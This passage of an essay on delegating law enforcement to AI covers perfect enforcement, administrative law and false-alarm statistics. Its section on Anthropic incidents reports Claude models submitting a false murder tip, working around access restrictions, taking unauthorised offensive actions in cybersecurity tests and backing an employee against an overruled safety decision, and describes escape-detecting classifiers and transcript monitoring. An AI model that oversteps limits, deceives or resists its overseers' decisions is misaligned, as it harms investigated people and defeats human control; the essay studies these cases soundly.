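A third objection is that machines would enforce the law too completely. Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato's remark that no law can prescribe what is best for everyone at once, because people and circumstances differ too much. In their experiment with a commuter's car, strict enforcement would have produced over 500 tickets in an hour, on a route with at most two police cars. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) gives the example of a man who speeds because his wife's waters have just broken. A judge can excuse him for that reason, but a speed camera can't detect it.

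Complete enforcement might also stop bad laws from changing. Custers compares lawbreaking to genetic variation, because most deviations are harmful, but without any, legislators may not notice that a rule has become unfair. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and some later repealed them. Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (2008) discusses red-light cameras and the web crawlers the music industry used to find illegal copies of songs. Custers cites it in arguing that governments should consider the effect on the law's development before deploying such technology.

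The case against perfect enforcement is strongest for acts that people can commit only in secret. England and Wales punished sex between men until 1967. If the police had detected every offence, many more gay men would have been in prison or afraid to have a partner, and fewer could have helped to change public opinion. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* concludes that the law must protect some lawbreaking, not just guarantee fair procedure. Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its laws to the maximum, even when the laws are just and resources are unlimited, but that stronger reasons can override this duty.

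#### Punishing is different from blocking

Open protest would still be possible under a machine that punishes lawbreaking but doesn't prevent it. Stanford CIS (2010), a blog post from a technology law centre, observes that Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus if technology had made it impossible. Parks was able to protest, although police arrested her and a court fined her. According to *Uncivil Obedience*, most accounts of civil disobedience involve breaking the law openly and accepting the punishment. The article itself is about protest through exaggerated obedience, which even perfect enforcement can't stop. For example, drivers who think a speed limit absurd could block a motorway by all keeping exactly to it.

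Automatic punishment could make open protest much harder. When police arrest thousands of marchers, they run out of cells and the courts run out of time, which has often helped protesters. A machine could fine 100,000 marchers the same evening. Kolt warns that complete enforcement by AI agents could suppress civil disobedience and give great power to whoever controls the agents.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out, however, that most lawbreaking is self-interested, such as fraud, theft and bribery, rather than protest, and shifts costs onto other people. The Stanford post raises the question of whether a society able to "switch off murder" would really decline to do so, and few people would defend a murderer's freedom to choose to kill.

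Tolerating violations can also keep bad laws in force, as Oei and Ring (2019) admit in *Falling Short in the Data Age*, their limited defence of leaving people room to fall short of the law. A legislature has little reason to repeal a rule that hardly anyone suffers from. Yet complete enforcement probably would not improve the law, according to *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a thought experiment about a machine that reports virtually every criminal. Voters would probably soon get rid of an absurd speed limit that cost them all money, but they would have less reason to repeal a law that hurt only an unpopular few.

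#### Who receives the mercy

The other reply to this objection is that officials have not shown mercy fairly. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), a study of American local ordinances, describes enforcement discretion as how much a person's exposure to a law depends on an official's choice instead of the person's own conduct. By that description, officials in a lenient system can also choose whom to target.

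Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello (2021) found that Florida Highway Patrol officers often recorded a speed on speeding tickets just below the point at which the fine rises, but did so less often for minority drivers than for white ones. They estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2020) analysed nearly 100 million American traffic stops and found that police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) notes that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions.

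Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce such bias, but it also moves discretion to the people who design the system. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) warns that developers can build unexamined value judgements into AI systems, where they become hard to audit or revise. An enforcement threshold is still easier to inspect than the habits of a thousand officers if it is published, but it may be harder to challenge than any officer's habits if it is not.

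A legislature could preserve some leniency without bringing back racial bias. Custers reports that supporters of a ban on traffic cameras in Iowa wanted drivers to have "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation. Cameras could give drivers of every race the same chance by ignoring nine in ten minor violations at random. A lottery can't consider a driver's reasons, such as a wife in labour, but an appeals official could, and could publish the decisions so that outsiders could check them for bias. The objection therefore supports human forgiveness after detection much better than it supports patchy detection by the police.

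### What administrative law requires of a delegation

Legislatures often give power to bodies whose work they can't follow in detail, such as drug regulators. Caputo suggests that the American law governing these agencies can guide delegation to AI, because agencies, like AI systems, know more than their overseers and may pursue their own aims. Other countries' rules differ, but most have some version of the requirements below.

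#### A clear mandate

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This limit has been weak in practice, since the Supreme Court struck down statutes on this ground in 1935 and then went decades without doing so again. But the Court expects Congress to be explicit when it delegates questions of major significance. Caputo would let an AI system work out the technical details of a safety threshold under clear guidance, with an accountable person accepting or rejecting the result. Some matters, such as military use of autonomous AI, might need human design or close human direction.

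The mandate should also cover any helpers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an old common-law rule that an agent may not delegate its authority without permission, except for purely routine acts. The rule doesn't bind AI agents, which are not agents in the legal sense. But the reason for it may apply even more strongly to them, since an AI agent can create others faster than anyone could review them.

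#### Reasons and review

An agency must give the true reasons for its decision and may not invent better ones afterwards. Courts check whether it considered the whole record, even if they can't judge the science. Caputo hopes that by studying an AI system's internal workings and written reasoning, researchers will learn more about its reasons than courts ever learn about an official's. This would require the written reasoning to match what the system actually did.

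Katyal describes a case in which a court demanded reasons from an algorithm's operator. A West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities had her Medicaid funding cut from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. The court found a lack of "ascertainable standards" because nobody had disclosed which factors the algorithm used or explained the result in her case.

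*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that judges reviewing systems too complex to explain should defer to an agency if technical auditors have verified that its system meets legal requirements, and should be more sceptical if the agency has not paid for such audits. This suits courts, which are better at checking procedure than mathematics. But an individual may learn very little about their own case from an audit of the whole system.

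#### Power to revoke

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) holds that accountability requires a person or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule, with an unbroken chain of authorisation behind them. A legislature can repeal an agency's powers, for example, and a government can dismiss the agency's head. Nobody can punish a camera, so a person or institution has to answer for it.

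The power to revoke the delegation also has to be usable in practice. If a regulator dismisses its inspectors after automating their work, switching the machine off would leave the law unenforced, so the minister would be very reluctant to do it despite having the legal power. A government that wants a real choice has to keep employing some people who can do the job without the machine.

### A factory closed for reasons nobody can give

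Suppose a statute lets an environmental regulator use an AI system to stop production at plants that are polluting a river. The system closes a dye works upstream of a town, although every reading is within the legal limits and no official can explain what triggered the closure. The works stays shut for six weeks, which costs its owner €900,000. Divers then find a cracked pipe leaking solvent into the river, which shows that the system had correctly identified the works as a polluter.

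Someone who judges authority by results will approve, since the closure protected the town's water. But nobody knew about the pipe on Tuesday, so the officials' decision to let the closure stand has to be justified by what they knew then, which was mainly the system's record. If 990 of its last 1,000 closures had proved correct, that would be strong evidence that this one was correct too. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about sniffer dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), holding that an alert from a dog with a good training record can justify a search, although the dog can't explain what it smelled. But a search requires much less evidence than a conviction.

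Knowing that the system has a good record also doesn't help the owner work out what to repair. If the system had identified the pipe, the works might have reopened within days. The closure also gives owners of other dye works no guidance on how to avoid one. Kolt similarly worries that people might be unable in practice to follow laws made by superhuman AI.

Democratic authorisation doesn't answer every objection to the closure. If parliament openly voted for this arrangement and can end it, the regulator was entitled to hold the power, but its silence is a fault in how it used that power. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades AI governance from "strong" to "failing", and counts inaccessible justifications as a sign of "strained" legitimacy. It grades accountability by whether there is information, debate and judgment. The officials have almost no information to give,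 so accountability is strained at best, and would be failing if no court or official could lift the order.

The regulator would have the most trouble in an American court. Judges would consider only the reasons it gave on Tuesday, so it could not defend the order by pointing to a pipe that divers found six weeks later. Under the standard in the West Virginia case, it would probably lose. It might win if judges deferred to audits and the system had passed one.

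When a system can't explain each decision, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests offering published principles, a short letter in plain language and a prompt second look instead. Abiri's aim is public acceptance, but here the second look would also have had a practical benefit. If the letter had promised an inspection within two days, divers might have found the pipe in the first week.

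The argument for discretion is weak here because no one is entitled to have a leak into drinking water tolerated. At most, a human inspector might sensibly have let the works drain its tanks before closing.

The regulator was therefore right to stop the works on the system's finding alone, but only for as long as a prompt inspection would take. Fining the owner on Tuesday would have been wrong even though the system was correct, because a fine, unlike a short stop, is an accusation, and no official could have said what the owner had done. After the divers' discovery, an official could point to the pipe and ask whether the owner should have maintained it better, and the owner could answer.

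## AI agents as enforcers of safety and environmental rules

No regulator is known to have an AI system that can close a dye works on its own. The best-known AI tools in environmental enforcement find possible violations, and people handle the rest. The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System uses AI to look for large methane leaks in satellite images. Analysts check what the software finds, and the programme then notifies the government or company concerned, but it cannot fine anyone. In 2025 it reported that governments and companies had responded to only about 12 per cent of its alerts, up from 1 per cent a year earlier, so better detection alone would not stop many leaks.

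Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit, uses AI to find ships in satellite radar images. In 2024 its researchers reported in *Nature* that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking data. Many of those vessels may have been fishing lawfully, so a coastguard still has to identify each ship and check whether it had permission to fish there.

### Proposals to go further

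On 4 November 2026 the science committee of Brazil's Senate approved Bill 1297/2026, on using AI, sensors and drones to protect and restore the environment, according to Senado Federal's *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). The bill would create a national system of digital environmental evidence and use AI to identify risks of fire and deforestation. Landowners would still need the usual licences and clearing permits. The environment committee still has to consider the bill.

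The bill would require human supervision of decisions that have legal effects. Brazil's land embargoes have such effects, but officials already check the satellite evidence before imposing one, so the requirement would change little at first. It would matter more if an AI agent compared the images with the permit records and drafted 200 embargoes a day. One official approving them all in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each. Whether that counts as supervision would matter greatly to a farmer with a valid permit, whose land could be embargoed by mistake.

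Legal scholars have considered giving AI agents more of the enforcement work. Kolt suggested that agents might issue citations from camera feeds. Kolt also points out that the law in practice applies to agents too, because their actions either comply with it or break it. In Kolt's example, a start-up's research agent collects data from websites and may breach their terms of service. An enforcement agent could likewise gather evidence unlawfully, and a court might then refuse to consider it.

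Caputo suggests a more modest use, in which an AI system decides where AI companies send their red-teamers, who test models by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Companies have too few red-teamers to test everything. The system would have to explain its choices, and a person would have to approve any very large shift. An environmental agency could allocate its inspectors in the same way. A poor allocation would waste visits and leave some violations undiscovered, but it would not itself be a punishment.

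*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person. An agent can act through the computer systems of several organisations, and a plant owner who receives an order from an agent needs to know whom to challenge. Such a register is hardly necessary for speed cameras, because they are fixed in place and people know which authority owns them.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

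Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including those of US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude was not enforcing any law, but an enforcement agent would also need to browse websites, fill in forms and persist with a difficult task.

On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, claiming to recall someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*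 (2026) reports that the site's records list the tip as spam and that it never reached the police.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for a two-month delay, though the tip and the disclosure were 81 days apart. The tip did little harm because no investigator read it. But if an enforcement agent sent 100 notices a day, and a fault that made one in ten of them wrong also took 81 days to come to light, 810 people would have received wrong notices.

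Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In some cases, it reached data that should have required an access token or a fee. This would be a serious fault in an enforcer, because many restrictions on investigators protect the people they investigate. An inspector who needs a warrant and has none must not enter, even if the case then collapses. An agent trained to finish its tasks might try to get around the missing warrant.

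The cases had minimal real-world impact, and Anthropic considers them much less severe than four incidents described in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

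Anthropic adds that the models never tried to do anything except solve their exercises, sometimes attempted to stop, and never tried to conceal evidence. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a fair point, but an enforcement agent would often have to decide whether a harm was real, and Claude's awareness of possible harm did not stop it in these exercises.

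*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing Claude's training. A company can run many tests without the live web. But a regulator whose agent sends real orders to plants could remove the risk of the agent bypassing its limits only by switching it off, and would then need people to do its work.

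According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, published incidents of this kind have made such harm legally foreseeable. A responsible official could therefore not approve an agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards. A court may soon have to decide which precautions are enough, at least for developers.

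Officials must also be able to overrule an agent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude reported that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test. The simulated chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern, but Claude then helped an employee challenge the decision. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour", though many people would admire a human inspector who did the same. Anthropic's standard is the right one for an enforcement agent, because the agent may be wrong about the violation and an official has to be able to close the case.

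### One violation in 100,000 checks

The most serious violations are usually rare, so most alarms from even a very accurate test are false. Suppose an agent checks the sensor records of 27,400 industrial ammonia tanks every day for a year, or about 10 million checks. If one check in 100,000 involves a leaking tank, there are 100 leaks to find. An agent that detects 99 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other checks will find 99 leaks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

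The agent finds 99 leaks and misses one. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, 0.1 per cent of the nearly 10 million checks where there is no leak. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms are true, so the false discovery rate is about 99 per cent, even though the agent is right in 99.9 per cent of checks.

A regulator that fined the owner after every alarm would fine about 101 innocent owners for each guilty one. The alarms are still very useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Inspectors who followed up every alarm would make about 28 visits a day and find a leak roughly every four days. If they visited 28 tanks a day at random, they would find about one leak every ten years.

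The regulator could ask for a more accurate agent. For nine in ten alarms to be true, the agent could raise only 11 false alarms a year, or about one in every 900,000 checks of sound tanks. This accuracy would be difficult to prove, because a tester would need about 2.7 million checks of sound tanks without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident of it.

### What a second test adds

A cheaper solution is to check each alarm with a second test. Suppose an inspector takes a gas detector to each of the 10,099 flagged tanks. The detector also catches 99 per cent of leaks and wrongly reports one at 0.1 per cent of sound tanks, and its errors are independent of the agent's. It confirms 98 of the 99 real leaks and only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms are true. The second test misses one real leak that the agent had caught. At €300 each, the visits cost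 about €3 million a year, or €31,000 for each real leak confirmed.

The regulator could save the cost of the visits by having a second copy of the same AI model read the same records. But an unusual temperature pattern might mislead both copies, just as Ruth Keller's scarf misled both of the people who checked her photograph. The second copy's usefulness as a check depends on its false positive rate among the tanks that the first copy wrongly flagged, not on its rate across all tanks, which would still be 0.1 per cent.

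| Chance that the second test repeats a false alarm | False alarms left | Share of remaining alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 1% |

Even a small overlap between the two tests' mistakes removes most of the benefit of the second test. If the second test has a 10 per cent chance of repeating each mistake, it removes nine in ten false alarms but still leaves ten false alarms for every true one. A second copy of the same AI can catch some random errors, but it can do little about mistakes that come from the training or the records.

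A model from another company may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. These were exam-style questions, so the 60 per cent figure can't simply go into the first column of the table, but it is a reason to measure the overlap before relying on a second model. The regulator could run both models on 100,000 records from tanks that inspectors know to be sound. The first would raise about 100 false alarms, and the regulator could count how many of them the second also raised.

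Anthropic's search for its own cybersecurity incidents shows how this works with much rarer events. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

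Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, staff would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find the four incidents. The first scan looked for internet addresses, which are much simpler than misconduct, so the two stages were less likely to share the same mistakes.

Anthropic already knew about the four incidents, so they served as test cases, and the search found them all. That is encouraging but weak evidence that it would also find incidents nobody knew of. A search that caught only half of all serious incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The reviewer was also a Claude model checking the work of other Claude models, so it might have shared a blind spot with them. People or a very different system could test for this by reading a random sample of cleared transcripts,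 but these events are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous.

### How agents differ from cameras

Seatbelt offences were 500 times as common in the earlier camera example as ammonia leaks are here. This difference affects testing as well as false alarms. A camera operator can collect hundreds of real offences in a day and check how many the software caught, but the tank regulator sees about 100 leaks a year. That is too few to distinguish reliably between an agent that catches 99 per cent of leaks and one that catches 96 per cent.

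Unlike a camera, an AI agent can apply a vague rule, such as a duty to keep tanks "in good condition", but it may interpret the rule differently from one day to the next. A regulator could check this by giving the agent the same 500 inspection files twice, then comparing both sets of answers with experienced inspectors' answers.

Alternatively, the agent could write the test instead of applying the rule. It would draft specific limits, such as a maximum depth of corrosion, and the regulator would publish them for comment. Caputo recommends this kind of public participation because the people affected often have local knowledge that officials lack. Ordinary software could then apply the final limits, and auditors would again have a fixed test to examine. But a tank that was dangerous in a way nobody had listed could still pass.

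A radar doesn't rely on information from the driver, but a tank owner supplies many of the maintenance records and explanations that the agent reads, and may have millions at stake. The factories in Gujarat and the city governments in China had similar reasons to influence their monitors, and many did. An agent that relies mainly on the owner's documents, however well it reads them, is therefore much weaker than one that relies on sensors the owner doesn't control.

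A fault in a shared AI model could also spread much further than the one in England's motorway cameras, which affected 154 cameras, all enforcing one kind of rule. A single model could check ammonia tanks, fishing boats and building sites in a dozen countries. Kolt warns that law in the hands of AI agents could become more centralised and brittle. Inspected companies may also use the same model as the regulator to check their own compliance. If it overlooked a certain kind of leak, both checks would fail, and both sets of records would show a safe tank.

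Agents would also enforce rules whose penalties are harder to reverse. A city can refund a €100 fine with interest, but if a regulator wrongly detains a fishing boat for five days of a ten-day season, the crew may lose half its income for the year, and a successful appeal can't reopen the season.

### When waiting is more dangerous

The best argument for letting a machine act first is that some harm happens before any person can check. Many railways have equipment that automatically brakes a train after it passes a red signal, and few people would argue that the driver should be heard first. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar safeguard that Anthropic uses on its own models. A classifier detects when a model tries to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a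 human. A mistaken block interrupts a test, which staff can presumably run again.

American law already accepts immediate orders of this kind from human inspectors. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt mining without a prior hearing if it posed an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant environmental harm. Mine owners could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. By contrast, some Brazilian landowners have waited years to have an embargo lifted.

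An automatic stop can be justified even if most stops are mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is true, *H* the harm a real leak does each minute, *t* the number of minutes before a person can check, and *K* the cost of a wrong stop. Acting first is better if

*q* × *H* × *t* > (1 − *q*) × *K*.

The earlier threshold for a sanction also applies here, with the cost of not acting being the harm done while waiting. Suppose an ammonia leak near homes does €50,000 of harm a minute, an inspector needs an hour to arrive, and closing a valve by mistake costs the owner €5,000. If 1 per cent of alarms are true, waiting for the inspector has an expected cost of €30,000 per alarm, while closing the valve costs about €5,000, so the agent should close it even though it will be wrong 99 times in 100.

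Over a year, the roughly 10,000 wrong stops would cost owners €50 million, and the 99 correct ones would prevent almost €300 million of harm. A levy of about €1,800 a year on each tank would compensate every owner whose tank the agent wrongly shut. That answers much of the objection that innocent owners pay for their neighbours' safety. Moreover, the neighbours never agreed to bear the risk of a leak while officials arranged a hearing.

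The conclusion depends heavily on how long a person takes to check. If a trained operator could look at the tank through a camera within five minutes, waiting would cost only about €2,500 per alarm and would be the better choice. The break-even point is about ten minutes. A regulator should therefore find out the cost of having an operator on duty day and night before letting an agent act alone.

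The shutdown itself also has to be safe. Closing a valve on a storage tank is usually harmless, but cutting the power to a cooling system could cause the accident that the agent was trying to prevent. An emergency stop should also end when the emergency does. If the order lapsed after 12 hours unless an official confirmed it, a site wouldn't stay closed just because a short-staffed agency hadn't reviewed the order.

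None of this supports an automatic fine, which would prevent no harm in the next ten minutes.

| Measure | Reversibility | Highest delegation level | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter or request for an inspection | Little to reverse | Detect only | Alarms that find violations far more often than random visits do |
| Pause until a prompt inspection | High, if the process can stop safely | Block the act outright | A risk large enough that waiting would cost more than a wrong stop |
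| Small fine | High, if refunds are quick and payment waits for the appeal | Impose a sanction open to appeal | A measured breach of a fixed test, and random audits that find few wrong fines |
| Closure or embargo lasting weeks or longer | Partial, since lost income and customers may not return | Propose a sanction | An independent second test, and reasons that an official can explain |
| Large fine, loss of a licence or permanent closure | Low | Propose a sanction | Independent evidence of what the owner did, and a hearing first |
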